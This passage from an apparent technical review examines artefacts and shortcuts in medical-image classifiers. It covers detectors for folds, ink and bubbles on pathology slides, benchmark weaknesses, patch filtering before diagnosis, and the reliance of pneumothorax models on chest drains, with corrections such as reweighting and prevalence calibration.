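In all three tests, insertion helped with dust and folds but made ink harder to detect. The ANHIR test is the most relevant to new material, because the classifier had trained only on slides from ACROBAT. The overall gain there was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.3). In the Radboud experiment, the enlarged training set also included data from the other two collections, so the large gain for bubbles may come partly from the extra data. None of the tests involved an artefact type absent from training.

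PathQCAug later applied the idea to a diagnostic model. A brief search found no larger study that repeated the detector experiment on slides from a new source, so it is still unclear whether inserted artefacts help a detector outside the collection it trained on.

### Training for types that nobody has listed

Some methods train a model to respond sensibly to unfamiliar images in general. In outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2019) proposed in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, a classifier trains on its ordinary images and on a large, varied set of irrelevant ones. For the irrelevant images, the loss rewards the model for being equally unsure about every class:

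L(θ) = E_in [−ln p_y(x)] + λ E_out [−(1/K) Σₖ ln pₖ(x′)].

The second term is smallest when each of the K classes has a probability of 1/K. Once the model is in use, the developer flags any image whose highest class probability falls below a threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues tested on types of outlier that were absent from training. But they worked with everyday photographs and text, where an outlier usually differs from a familiar class much more than a faint fold differs from tissue.

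Guha Roy and colleagues (2022) applied a related idea to skin photographs in *Does your dermatology classifier know what it doesn't know?* They gave the model the common skin conditions as ordinary classes and added several abstention classes, one for each rare condition in the training set. The sum of the abstention probabilities is the model's estimate that the condition is not one of the common ones. The loss has a fine part and a coarse part,

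L = −ln p_y(x) − λ ln P_g(x),

where P_g is the total probability of the group, common or rare, to which the image belongs. Using several abstention classes makes sense because rare conditions do not look alike, and a single class would have to cover all of them. The rare conditions in the test were different from those in training.

In *Many tasks make light work*, Baugh and colleagues (2023) trained a network to locate synthetic anomalies that they had added to healthy brain scans and chest radiographs. They created the anomalies in several ways, such as blending in foreign patches or distorting the anatomy. They left some kinds out of training to check whether the network was learning to find anomalies in general or only the kinds it had trained on. The final test used real disease, which was also absent from training.

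These experiments test unseen types better than any of the artefact studies above, but in the two medical ones the unseen material was disease. Software that treats everything unfamiliar as an artefact and removes it could therefore discard a rare skin cancer. The model should instead send images containing unfamiliar material to a specialist.

Adapting the skin experiment to artefacts would be straightforward. A developer could train abstention classes for bubbles, folds and ink, then test the model on dust, fibres and floaters. The developer could also test it on a set of rare tumours to count how often it mistakes disease for an artefact. A limited search found no study that had done all of this.

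### Detectors trained only on clean tissue

Most recent clean-only detectors for pathology use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. After training on clean tissue, the detector adds noise to a new patch and tries to predict the noise it added. If z is a compressed version of the patch and ε the noise, the noisy version at step t is

z_t = √ᾱ_t z + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε,

where ᾱ_t falls towards zero as the amount of noise increases. If ε̂ is the predicted noise, the error at position u is the average over channels of (ε̂(u) − ε(u))². A high error suggests that the tissue differs from the clean training tissue.

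An image can differ from the training data in many ways. *Diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection in digital pathology* (Linmans et al., 2024) compared several methods that train without labels, and reported AUROCs of up to 0.94 and 0.87 for diffusion on two patch-level tasks. The tests included the CAMELYON16 lymph nodes, where the unusual tissue is metastatic cancer. *Are We Ready for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology?* (Falahkheirkhah and Bhargava, 2024) distinguishes new classes of tissue from changes in an image's appearance. Benchmarks like these deliberately keep the unusual material out of training, but a high score does not show that a detector can separate artefacts from disease.

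*DiffusionQC* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied the method specifically to artefacts, and *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* (Moutselos and Maglogiannis, 2026) reimplemented it from the published description. The original trains on artefact patches as well as clean ones, using a contrastive term that pushes apart the model's internal representations of the two. The artefact patches are of the same four types as those in the test (blur, pen marks, folds and bubbles). In the reimplementation, the contrastive term raised the F1 score from 0.673 to 0.688, and a second training run gave a similar gain. The gain came from pen marks, not from the folds and bubbles that Wang and colleagues had hoped to detect better.

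In *Conditioning noise is a free regularizer for LoRA fine-tuning* (2026), the same two researchers found that removing an artefact type from the contrastive training did not affect how well the detector found that type. This encouraging result is the closest any of these artefact studies comes to testing on an unseen type. But the contrastive term contributed so little that the result may only show that the detector did not depend on those examples.

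Another reason to be cautious about calling the artefacts unseen is that, before fine-tuning, the diffusion model had trained on a large collection that included slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, which was also the source of the test slides. Nearly all slides contain artefacts, so that earlier training probably included some.

Clean-only detectors also find some artefacts much better than others, and which ones they find best depends on how the detector works. *Conditioning noise* compares the diffusion detector with one that takes a patch's features from the foundation model UNI2-h and measures how far they are from those of the most similar clean patches. The table shows how well each detector separates artefacts from clean tissue, measured as Cohen's d, the difference between the average scores divided by their standard deviation.

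| Artefact type | Diffusion error | Distance between UNI2-h features |
|---|---|---|
| Air bubbles | 1.4 to 1.6 | 2.42 |
| Blur | 2.0 to 2.2 | 0.34 |

Moutselos and Maglogiannis suggest that foundation models learn to disregard changes such as blur, which would make them useful for diagnosis but poor at detecting those changes. Combining the two detectors might cover both types, but the researchers have not tested this.

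Performance on new slides was even worse for folds. The diffusion detector found 47% of the annotated fold area on the development slides but only 4% to 5% on GrandQC's test set, where the folds are smaller and thinner. Training included no fold labels in either case. A method that needs no list of artefact types can therefore still fail on a common type when it looks slightly different at another hospital.

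### What counts as clean

A detector trained only on clean images can flag normal tissue that its training set leaves out. *The Effect of Tissue Detection on False Positives of Diffusion-Based Artifact Detection* traces many false alarms to the step that separates tissue from glass. That step used a colour saturation threshold set separately for each slide. It often classified fat and the air sacs of the lung as background, because most of their area is empty space between thin walls. The detector therefore never trained on them and flagged them as artefacts on new slides.

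To test this explanation, Moutselos and Maglogiannis rebuilt the clean training set with different tissue-detection methods. They used 16 slides and always tested on slides excluded from training. The false-positive rate is the share of tissue that the detector flagged on slides without annotated artefacts.

| Clean training set | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Saturation-based tissue detection | 10.2% |
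| The same, with marker ink removed | 10.3% |
| Entropy-based detection, with ink removed | 1.6% |
| The same, reduced to the size of the saturation-based set without ink | 1.3% |
| GrandQC's tissue masks, with ink removed | 0.9% |

Entropy-based detection finds tissue by texture instead of colour, so it keeps thin-walled tissue. The fourth row shows that the improvement did not come from using more patches. On one fatty breast slide, the rate fell from 47% to 7%. These figures come from only four clean slides, but the effect appeared on all four and again with a second random seed.

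The correction did not reduce the detector's sensitivity, which was already low for some artefact types. With the entropy-based set, the detector found 67% of the blurred area and 58% of the pen marks, but only 15% of the folds and 10% of the air bubbles. The false-positive rate fell much less on slides from other centres, from 22.6% to 17.7%, and the confidence interval for that reduction just included no change.

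The choice of clean tissue affected the feature-based detector differently. Its false-positive rate fell only from 10.6% to 9.0%, and it flagged 98% of the one frozen section, which the diffusion detector handled well. So a training set that suits one kind of detector may not suit another.

### Problems with the benchmarks

Several of these results rely on AIRAQC, a public set of 50 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas with outlined artefacts. By design, the annotators marked artefacts only within the tissue, not on the surrounding glass. If a detector correctly flags 100 mm² of pen and 40 mm² of it lies on the glass, those 40 mm² count as false positives, and the measured precision is 60% instead of 100%. A detector that ignores the glass gets a better score without being better at recognising pen.

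AIRAQC was also the complete test set for an earlier supervised detector. Wang and colleagues split it into 16 training slides and 24 test slides, and Moutselos and Maglogiannis kept that split. A detector that uses the split is not tested on its training slides, but its score is based on 24 slides from a set that other developers may use in full. The training and test slides also come from the same annotation project. A hospital that buys the detector will run it on its own slides, which come from outside that project.

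Even 24 slides overstates the amount of evidence. Four of them contain 70% of the annotated artefact pixels that count towards the score, so the overall score mostly reflects those four. If wᵢ is the number of annotated pixels on slide i, the effective sample size is

n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ².

The effective number of slides here is 6.2. This measure equals the actual number of slides when they all have the same amount of annotation, and falls as a few slides account for more of it. Moutselos and Maglogiannis estimate that the confidence interval for a single F1 score spans nearly 0.4, while published comparisons often rely on differences of 0.01 or 0.02. They could not establish whether the diffusion detector was better or worse than GrandQC on these slides. Choosing the detection threshold on the test slides, which is common practice, raised F1 by a further 0.016 in their experiments,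 about as much as the contrastive term did.

Comparing two detectors on the same slides is more precise than estimating either score alone, so even this small set was enough to confirm the effect of the contrastive term. Detectors that differ more in method fail on different slides, so noise can hide the difference between their scores.

Before scoring an artefact detector, software has to decide which parts of a slide count as tissue, and most papers do not explain how. In the reconstruction by Moutselos and Maglogiannis, this step removed 41.4% of the annotated blur but only 2.6% of the annotated air bubbles. The choice changed the reported sensitivity for one artefact type by 0.36. Simple tissue detectors look for strong colour or sharp local detail, and blur weakens both, so they tend to discard the blurred tissue that the benchmark is supposed to test. Adjusting the threshold does not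 solve this, because any setting strict enough to exclude glass also excludes some blurred tissue. It would be more reliable to outline the tissue by hand, including the out-of-focus parts, and score every artefact detector within the same outline.

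## Removing flagged regions before diagnosis

Once a detector has flagged a region as foreign material, a laboratory can drop it before the diagnostic model runs, reduce its weight, leave it in, or ask a person to look at it. Kahaki and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which the detector filters out affected patches and the diagnostic model receives the rest. This is simple, and it keeps any material the detector catches from affecting the diagnosis. But any good tissue in the dropped patches is lost too, and the diagnosis does not show that it is missing.

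### What each choice costs

Reducing a patch's weight instead of deleting the patch does less harm when the detector is wrong, but it can leave an artefact with too much influence. If q is the detector's estimate of the probability that a patch is an artefact, multiplying the attention weight by 1 − q is the same as adding ln(1 − q) to the patch's score. At q = 0.9 the score falls by 2.3 points. A foreign patch that scored 3 points above the patient's tissue would still weigh twice as much as an ordinary patch, and q would have to reach 0.99 to bring it down to a fifth. A tumour patch with q = 0.3 keeps 70% of its weight before rescaling, whereas a filter that dropped everything above 0.25 would delete it. Parreño Centeno and colleagues list down-weighting among the possible uses of their artefact class, but did not test it.

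Leaving a flagged region in the image keeps all the tissue available for diagnosis. This makes sense when the artefact is slight, or when tests have shown that the diagnostic model performs well despite it.

Human review takes time, and false alarms can make up most of the work. Suppose a hospital produces a million slides a year, 3% of them contaminated, and its detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Staff would have to check 27,000 contaminated slides and 48,500 clean ones. At a minute each, that is about 1,260 hours a year. But a person can fix the problem. Parreño Centeno and colleagues mention a tool called SlideInspect that recommends scanning the slide again, remounting it or cutting a new section.

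The choice can vary by region. Parreño Centeno and colleagues suggest discarding empty background, excluding or reviewing badly damaged tissue, and often keeping tissue with mild artefacts.

### Good tissue in dropped patches

Software usually cuts a slide along a fixed grid, so a patch can contain both an artefact and good tissue. In *Fully Automatic Content-Aware Tiling Pipeline for Pathology Whole Slide Images*, Jabar, Busund and colleagues (2025) point out three kinds of patch that are commonly lost: those at the tissue edge that are mostly glass, those with a small fold, and those with pen over readable tissue.

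A rule that drops every patch containing any artefact discards more tissue when the patches are larger. In one of the collections that Parreño Centeno and colleagues annotated, it would drop about 30% of squares 512 pixels wide but 51% of squares 1,024 pixels wide, from the same tissue.

The software that Jabar and colleagues developed compares each patch with four overlapping neighbours and selects those with the most usable tissue. It discards a patch when pen covers nearly all of it, and otherwise uses a generative network to remove the ink. Choosing an overlapping patch is safe because its pixels are real, but removing ink is riskier. The network can work from tissue that is still partly visible under translucent ink, but it has to generate the tissue under opaque ink without that information, and a diagnosis should not depend on invented cells. The accuracy figures in their abstract,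 all above 95%, are for artefact detection rather than diagnosis.

### Masking artefacts with GrandQC

Weng and colleagues measured how masking artefacts with GrandQC affects models that find tumours. They ran a colorectal and a lung model on regions of benign tissue that contained artefacts. The artefacts caused false tumour detections in 7 of 33 regions with the colorectal model and 18 of 105 with the lung model. (The paper gives the second figure as 18.1%, but 18 of 105 is 17.1%.) With masking, neither model produced any false detections.

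This is good evidence that the artefacts caused the false alarms. Masking can also prevent the model from detecting real tumours, but benign regions contain none, so they can't be used to measure how often that happens.

A second test, which did include tumour, used 126 lung and 121 colorectal regions. The team digitally blurred at least 30% of each region and compared the models with and without masking. Masking improved both sensitivity and specificity. The gain in sensitivity is surprising, since a model cannot find tumour in an area that the mask hides. Perhaps the scoring left out the masked pixels, in which case the results apply only to the remaining tissue. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that masking does not help a model detect anything in the affected areas, and suggest alerting a pathologist when those areas are large. The blur had the same range of strengths as the synthetic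 blur in GrandQC's training data, so the test was easier than one with unfamiliar artefacts.

In a third test, one of the researchers checked by eye how the software detected cells on 200 slides of colorectal cancer. He found that artefacts made it detect nonexistent cells and misclassify others, and that masking prevented these errors. All three tests concern regions or cells, so they do not show whether masking improves the diagnosis of a whole slide.

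### Filtering lymph-node slides

Parreño Centeno and colleagues did test whole-slide diagnosis. They used the CAMELYON16 lymph nodes again, with 244 slides and 4,000 patches from each. This time they drew the patches from every 256-pixel square on the slide, including bare glass. Their program put each slide's squares in a fixed random order and took the first 4,000 that satisfied the rule under test. They trained new CLAM models for each rule, using five-fold cross-validation and three random seeds.

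With no rule, the AUROC was 0.758. Excluding patches with more than 50% background raised it to 0.839.

| Patches excluded | Change in AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Over 50% background | +0.082 (0.034 to 0.132) |
| Over 20% artefact, or over 10% | No clear difference |
| Over 0.1% artefact | −0.047 (−0.074 to −0.020) |

The intervals do not correct for the number of rules, which was 15 in all.

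Excluding background probably helps more by improving sampling than by removing misleading material. Most of a slide can be glass, so many randomly drawn patches may contain no tissue. Under a combined rule that allowed at most 30% background and 0.1% artefact, tumour made up 5.6% of the patches from tumour slides (about 222 per slide), compared with 1.1% (about 45 per slide) in the random draw. The models' attention also picked out tumour more accurately, even after the team adjusted for the larger number of tumour patches. A laboratory that already removes glass, or that processes every patch, would probably benefit less.

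The same reasoning may explain why the strictest artefact rule did harm. The rule keeps clean glass, which contains no artefact, but removes tissue with a trace of it. Suppose the pool is 80% glass and 20% tissue, and the rule removes 30% of the tissue patches but no glass. Tissue then falls to 14.9% of the pool, and a bag of 4,000 patches has about 596 tissue patches instead of 800. Consistent with this explanation, combining the same 0.1% artefact limit with the 30% background limit gave an average AUROC of 0.847, the best of the nine combined rules. But none of the nine did better on average than the 50% background limit alone, so excluding artefacts brought no measurable benefit once most of the glass was gone.

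Artefacts may still have mattered, because the detection network classed most of the scanner marks as background. A background rule therefore removed those marks, while an artefact rule could leave them in. Some of the gain credited to removing glass may have come from removing scanner marks, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

The starting point was also unusually weak. CLAM's own tissue selection, which draws on a different pool of patches, had an average AUROC of 0.886, compared with 0.847 for the combined rule. Both figures are averages over the separate test folds, whereas 0.758 and 0.839 come from pooling the folds. CLAM's simpler method scored higher although it had let in the scanner marks. On 17 slides, all three versions of the CLAM model disagreed with all three versions trained under the combined rule. The CLAM versions were right on 14 of these slides and the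 filtered versions on two, with mixed results on the last. Because the patch pools differed, this does not show that filtering made the diagnosis worse, but it gives a laboratory no reason to replace ordinary tissue selection with these rules.

The same filter should apply in training and in use. In one test, removing mostly-background patches from the input of already trained models raised one normal slide's average tumour probability from 0.264 to 0.495, and two of the three models' predictions changed to tumour.

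### Filtering lung tissue

In the lung experiment described earlier, the team varied the amount of artefact allowed in the training patches. The table also shows how each limit affected the number of available patches and how much the accuracy varied between training runs.

| Artefact allowed | Candidate patches | Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25,748 | 0.874 ± 0.038 |
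| Up to 1% | 31,880 | 0.892 ± 0.019 |
| Up to 5% | 35,276 | 0.892 ± 0.010 |
| Any amount | 45,211 | 0.880 ± 0.015 |

Strict exclusion discarded about 43% of the candidates. The experiment can't establish which limit is best, because the largest difference in accuracy, 0.018, is less than half the standard deviation of the strict models, and the test patches came from only ten patients, five who supplied cancer tissue and five normal tissue.

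The experiment also gave every model the same number of training patches, so it did not test the most obvious drawback of strict filtering. A laboratory with a strict rule would have fewer patches to train on, which might make its model worse.

The models differed more in the kinds of error they made than in accuracy. The strictly trained model detected 87.3% of cancer patches and correctly classified 87.6% of normal ones. The model whose training allowed up to 5% artefact detected 92.7% of cancer patches but misclassified more normal tissue. A laboratory that mainly wants to avoid missing cancer might prefer the looser rule, if the difference is confirmed in more patients.

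### What a pathologist would keep

Parreño Centeno and colleagues tested whether such rules match expert judgement by asking a pathologist from another institution to review 100 small image crops without seeing the annotations. He judged 43 usable, 45 unusable and 12 uncertain. The team compared the 88 definite answers with a rule that accepts a crop if it has at most 1% artefact and at least 50% tissue.

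| Source of the artefact estimate | Usable crops rejected | Unusable crops kept |
|---|---|---|
| Expert annotations | 22 of 43 | 1 of 45 |
| Detection network | 18 of 43 | 5 of 45 |

Both versions agreed with the pathologist on 65 of the 88 crops (73.9%), but the network's version kept more usable crops and more unusable ones. The agreement rate does not show this difference, which matters because keeping an unusable crop may cause a false alarm, while a rejected crop may contain the tumour.

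The pathologist's judgement of whether an artefact was present matched the annotations in all 100 crops, so the disagreement was over how much artefact makes a crop unusable. The rule rejected 22 crops that he considered usable, and 21 of them had between 5% and 10% artefact. Those 21 were about half of the sample's 41 crops in that range. Raising the limit to 10% would recover them but also keep up to 20 crops that he had rejected or was unsure about.

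The sample provides little evidence about limits below 5%, because every crop had either no artefact or at least 5%. It also contained far more artefact than usual, with only 22% of crops free of it, compared with 70% of squares that size in the collection they came from. The rule would therefore reject a smaller share of usable tissue in routine work. One pathologist's view of what is readable also may not match what a model can interpret.

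### The objection to pre-screening

Foreign tissue is harder to filter out than ink or folds. Irmakci and colleagues see serious problems with having either people or a model screen slides for contaminants before diagnosis. Hospitals need diagnostic models because there are fewer pathologists and more specimens, so adding a human check would defeat the purpose. They also argue, as described earlier, that a screening model able to recognise all foreign tissue without discarding rare disease would make the single-purpose diagnostic model unnecessary.

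The argument is strong for tumours because an aggressive cancer may lose the features that identify its organ, so deciding whether it belongs on the slide can be as hard as making the diagnosis. The argument is weaker for normal tissue because a model can learn to distinguish bowel from prostate without being able to tell cancerous prostate from benign, and such a model would not replace the diagnostic one. Normal and benign tissue also accounted for most of the contamination in both arms of the 1994 survey.

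A screener also doesn't have to catch everything to be useful. A hospital could build one for the few tissues that its own procedures often add, such as skin or bowel in prostate biopsies, or umbilical cord in blocks of placental membranes. The hospital would have plenty of examples to train on and could check the results on its own slides. A developer might insert these same tissues during training, but with a separate screener, staff can see what it flagged and switch it off. The screener would not remove contaminants outside its list, including the bladder tumour that caused most of the trouble for the Northwestern prostate model.

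Even a narrow screener with a low average error rate can discard disease, because patches from the same tumour look alike and the screener may remove them together. If it wrongly removed 1% of prostate patches at random, a tumour of 50 patches would usually lose one or none. But if a patient's cancer forms glands that resemble bowel, the screener may remove all 50, even though its error rate over thousands of ordinary biopsies is below 1%.

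For this reason, a narrow screener is safer when it flags tissue than when it deletes it. The laboratory could run the diagnostic model with and without the flagged patches, and send the slide to a pathologist only if the diagnosis changes. The second run would take little computation because the feature vectors already exist, and the procedure could save pathologists a lot of review. In the Northwestern test, 10% bladder tissue caused about 31 extra false positives among 314 benign prostate cases, so if a screener had flagged the bladder tissue in all 314, roughly one in ten would have needed review. None of these studies tested this procedure.

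Irmakci and colleagues recommend keeping a pathologist involved in clinical decisions, partly because recognising contaminants is a basic skill. They also cite Pantanowitz and colleagues, who adapted an image-search system called Yottixel to suggest where a floater came from. The adapted system relies on a pathologist to select the suspicious tissue, so a screener could help by pointing it out.

Comparing the diagnoses with and without the flagged region works only for material that lies beside the patient's tissue. If a fold or thick ink covers the only visible tumour, the model may classify the slide as benign both times. The laboratory then needs a clean slide, a new scan or another section, even if the model's confidence score is high.

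## When the artefact goes together with the diagnosis

Filtering and random augmentation both work poorly for an artefact that tends to accompany the disease. The best-studied example is the chest drain, a tube that doctors often use to treat a pneumothorax by letting out the air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Radiographs that show a drain therefore often also show a pneumothorax. A model can score well by finding drains without learning what a pneumothorax looks like.

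A model that relies on chest drains to detect pneumothorax is least reliable for untreated patients, who need it most because, unlike patients with a drain, they may not have a diagnosis yet. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) point out in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* that an untreated pneumothorax can be life-threatening, while a treated one is usually harmless.

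### Drains in pneumothorax images

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reviewed the errors of a model trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest radiographs from 30,805 patients. A radiologist noticed that many of the pneumothoraces the model missed had no chest drain. He then checked every pneumothorax image in the test set for a drain and found one in 80% of them. The model's AUROC was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

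The overall AUROC was 0.87, which doesn't show the weaker result. If the team had compared both groups with the same negative images, the overall value would have been the weighted average of the two groups' values, 0.91. The comparison must have differed in some way, so the size of the gap between the groups is approximate.

In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) found that pneumothoraces with and without a drain were very similar in size, which suggests that those without a drain are not harder to see because they are smaller. They tested several algorithms on 3,062 radiographs of patients lying down at a Munich hospital, and radiologists recorded the size of each pneumothorax and whether the patient had a drain. Of the 677 one-sided pneumothoraces, 75% had a drain, compared with 13% of the images without pneumothorax. Among the pneumothoraces,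 40% of those with a drain and 41% of those without were under 1 cm.

One of their prototypes, Algorithm 1, still had an AUROC of 0.767 with tubes and 0.601 without. When the positive images had no tube and the negative ones did, it could not tell them apart at all. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* reports that CheXNet, a widely used public model, also performed poorly on tube-free pneumothoraces of every size.

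A model's reliance on drains can also look like sex bias. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined a pneumothorax model that performed differently on men and women, who had drains at different rates. After the researchers balanced the data by drain, the performance gap was no longer significant.

### Why random insertion is not enough

Suppose drains appear in 80% of positive images and 10% of negative ones, which is close to the rates in Munich. A drain is then 8 times as common with the disease as without it. A developer might try to weaken this link by inserting drains into half of all drain-free images, whatever their diagnosis, or by inserting them only into negative images.

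| Training set | Positives with a drain | Negatives with a drain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 10% | 8 |
| Drains added to half of all drain-free images | 90% | 55% | 1.6 |
| Drains added to 78% of drain-free negatives | 80% | 80% | 1 |

Random insertion lowers the ratio from 8 to 1.6, so a drain is still evidence of disease, although much weaker.

After drains are inserted at random, the absence of a drain is as informative as before. In the original set, 20% of positives and 90% of negatives have no drain, so a drain-free image is 4.5 times as common without the disease. After insertion the figures are 10% and 45%. The ratio is the same because inserting drains at the same rate in both groups removes the same fraction of drain-free images from each. With equal numbers of positive and negative images, only 18% of drain-free images show a pneumothorax, so the model can still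 learn to give untreated patients a low score.

Inserting drains only into negatives can remove both clues. If r₁ is the share of positives with a drain and r₀ the share of negatives, the developer has to insert drains into a fraction

q = (r₁ − r₀) / (1 − r₀)

of the drain-free negatives. In the example this is 0.7/0.9, or 78%. Drains then appear in 80% of both groups, and neither the presence nor the absence of one says anything about the diagnosis.

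### Real drains and pasted drains

This calculation assumes that the model can't tell a pasted drain from a real one. But pasting can leave soft edges or a slight difference in sharpness. A pasted drain may also lie in the wrong place or lack the things that usually come with a real one, such as stitches, monitoring wires or air under the skin.

If the model can tell the difference, it has three kinds of image to learn from. In a set of 100 positive and 100 negative images, the targeted scheme gives these numbers:

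| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Real drain | 80 | 10 |
| Pasted drain | 0 | 70 |
| No drain | 20 | 20 |

Real drains are still 8 times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it, and a pasted drain always indicates that the patient does not have it. The model would rarely raise a false alarm on test images with pasted drains, so it would appear to have stopped using drains to make its diagnosis. In the clinic, it would still raise too many false alarms for patients whose lung has re-expanded but who still have a drain.

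The scheme would still help untreated patients, because half of the drain-free training images now show a pneumothorax. Random insertion would not help even these patients if the model recognises pasted drains, because it can then treat an image with a pasted drain as drain-free, and both original clues remain.

One way to hide the difference is to edit positive and negative images in the same way. A developer could erase some drains from positive images, paste others into negative ones, and put the remaining images through the same software so that signs of editing are equally common in both groups. The final test still needs real images of patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax, and of patients with an untreated pneumothorax.

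### Balancing real images

A developer who knows which images contain drains can break the link between drains and the diagnosis without editing any pixels. The simplest method gives equal total weight to four groups: positive and negative images, each with and without a drain. After weighting, real drains are equally common in positive and negative images, and there are no pasted drains for the model to recognise.

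The drawback is that a few images have a large influence on training. With 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative images at the example's rates, only 100 negatives have a drain, and each needs a weight of 5. The 2,000 images then provide about as much information as 920 equally weighted ones, by the formula for effective sample size given earlier.

In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026) used balancing as part of a larger experiment. A clinician told an AI coding agent that drains might mislead a pneumothorax model, and the agent wrote the training program. ChestX-ray14 has no drain labels, so the agent trained a drain detector on a small labelled set and used the detector's predictions as labels.

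It then balanced the groups and added gradient reversal. In this method a second network tries to predict the drain from the model's internal features, while the model adjusts the features to make that prediction fail. If ℓ_disease and ℓ_drain are the losses for the two tasks, the part of the model that computes the features minimises

ℓ_disease − λ ℓ_drain.

On real images without drains, the AUROC for pneumothorax rose in all five test sets. It rose from 0.873 to 0.963 on VinDr-CXR, a public collection, and from 0.701 to 0.898 on images from a hospital in Nagoya. It rose from 0.817 to 0.861 on SIIM-ACR, but Rueckel and colleagues note that the SIIM images they used came from ChestX-ray14, so SIIM-ACR may not be an independent test.

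The model's errors also depended less on drains. On the internal test set, the share of false positives that had a drain fell from 40% to 19%, close to the 16% expected if drains made no difference.

This is the best evidence here that breaking the link helps untreated patients on real images from other hospitals. But the agent also changed how the program mixed images and softened labels during training, and the published comparison does not separate the effects. The model is also far from reliable, detecting about 68% of pneumothoraces in drain-free images at its default threshold.

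### Correcting the prediction afterwards

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, argue that ordinary training rewards a model for relying on drains. Training encourages calibration, meaning that about 80% of the images with a predicted probability of 80% should have the disease. In the worked example, with equal numbers of each diagnosis, 89% of images with a drain are positive, compared with 18% of those without. A calibrated model has to use these different base rates, which are correct for patients like those in the training set but misleading for patients still waiting for a diagnosis.

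The correction replaces both starting points with the same one. If πg is the share of positive images in a group, a prediction adjusted to a common share of 50% has

new odds = old odds × (1 − πg) / πg.

Suppose the model gives a probability of 95% to a patient with a drain and 40% to one without. The formula divides the first patient's odds of 19 by 8, which gives a new probability of 70%. It multiplies the second patient's odds of 0.67 by 4.5, which gives 75%, so the untreated patient now ranks higher. In practice, Kina and Petersen fit a separate correction to the validation images of each group.

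They tested this on a training set in which 75% of pneumothorax images had a drain and 75% of the other images did not. They then measured AUROC on two kinds of test set. In the aligned set, every positive image had a drain and no negative image did. In the misaligned set, it was the other way round.

| Model | Aligned AUROC | Misaligned AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, ordinary training | 0.995 | 0.226 |
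| DenseNet, corrected | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MedImageInsight, ordinary training | 0.898 | 0.642 |
| MedImageInsight, corrected | 0.730 | 0.893 |

A misaligned AUROC of 0.226 means the DenseNet usually gave a healthy patient with a drain a higher score than a sick patient without one. The correction did not change the network, so its features must already have contained some information about the pneumothorax itself.

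MedImageInsight, a medical foundation model that the team kept frozen, already relied less on drains before the correction. Afterwards, it did better on the misaligned set than on the aligned one, which suggests that the correction went too far and a drain now made the model less likely to predict the disease.

The test sets were small, with only 100 images in the balanced one. The team had also labelled drains with a detector and discarded the uncertain cases, so the remaining drains may have been unusually obvious. A hospital would need to know whether each new patient has a drain, and if its software missed a faint one, the image would receive the wrong correction.

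No correction can recover information that the features lack. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) tested several encoders on small pneumothoraces. With only a simple classifier trained on the frozen encoder's features, every model performed at chance when there was no chest tube.

### Training the model where to look

The methods above require someone to identify the drain as a problem. Rueckel and colleagues instead had people outline the pneumothorax. Their final prototype, Algorithm 2, learned to find the displaced edge of the lung and to decide whether the image showed a pneumothorax. They used the radiologists' records of tubes only to test it, not to train it.

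| | Without a tube | With a tube | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | 0.601 | 0.767 | 0.166 |
| Algorithm 2 | 0.831 | 0.892 | 0.061 |

The figures are AUROCs for one-sided pneumothoraces. The bias shrank but did not disappear, and it was strongest for pneumothoraces under 1 cm. Rueckel and colleagues suggest that training included too few of these, because many were too small to outline.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the outlines. Algorithm 1 had a similar design and outlines for 47% of its positive training images, yet it relied heavily on tubes. Algorithm 2 had outlines for all of its positive training images, but it also trained on images from more hospitals, including a few from the Munich hospital that supplied the test images. Several of the researchers worked for Siemens Healthineers, which developed the prototypes.

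The opposite approach is to mark the artefact and penalise the model for using it. *Interpretations are useful* (2019) proposed penalties on a network's explanations, which are estimates of how much each part of the input contributed to the answer. A simple version of the loss is

L = ℓ(f(x), y) + λ Σᵤ m(u) e(u)²,

where m(u) is 1 if pixel u belongs to the artefact and 0 otherwise, and e(u) is the pixel's estimated contribution. For skin photographs, the mask could cover a coloured plaster beside a mole.

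The penalty depends on how accurate the explanation e(u) is. One common choice for e(u) is the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the pixel changed slightly. When a model is 99% sure, small changes to the image hardly affect its output, so the gradient on a drain can be close to zero even if removing the whole drain would reverse the diagnosis. The consistency term described earlier measures this effect directly, but it needs a second version of the image.

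### Ink, rulers and frames in skin photographs

Winkler and colleagues (2019) examined how surgical ink around a mole affects a neural network that recognises melanoma. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* appears to refer to their study when it describes a network that rated several benign moles as more suspicious if they had markings next to them. The network's specificity fell significantly.

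Other evidence suggests that the area around a lesion can carry a lot of information about the label. *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019) describes an experiment that gradually removed information about the lesion and measured how well networks still performed. *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images* (2022) cites earlier work in which models did fairly well even with the lesion removed from the image.

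*Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) tried inserting the artefacts during training. The researchers first counted how often different artefacts appeared in benign and malignant images. Black frames, which surround some photographs, were strongly associated with malignancy, and ruler marks less strongly. Inserting a frame into test images changed many predictions in all three network designs. Inserting a ruler also lowered accuracy, but by less.

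Training with inserted frames and rulers significantly reduced the number of predictions that changed, and sometimes also improved the F1 score on the original images. However, the frames came from only six masks, and the test also used inserted artefacts, so a network could learn to ignore these frames and still use real ones. If the frames were added to benign and malignant images at the same rate, the worked example also applies, and a missing frame would still be a sign that the lesion is benign.

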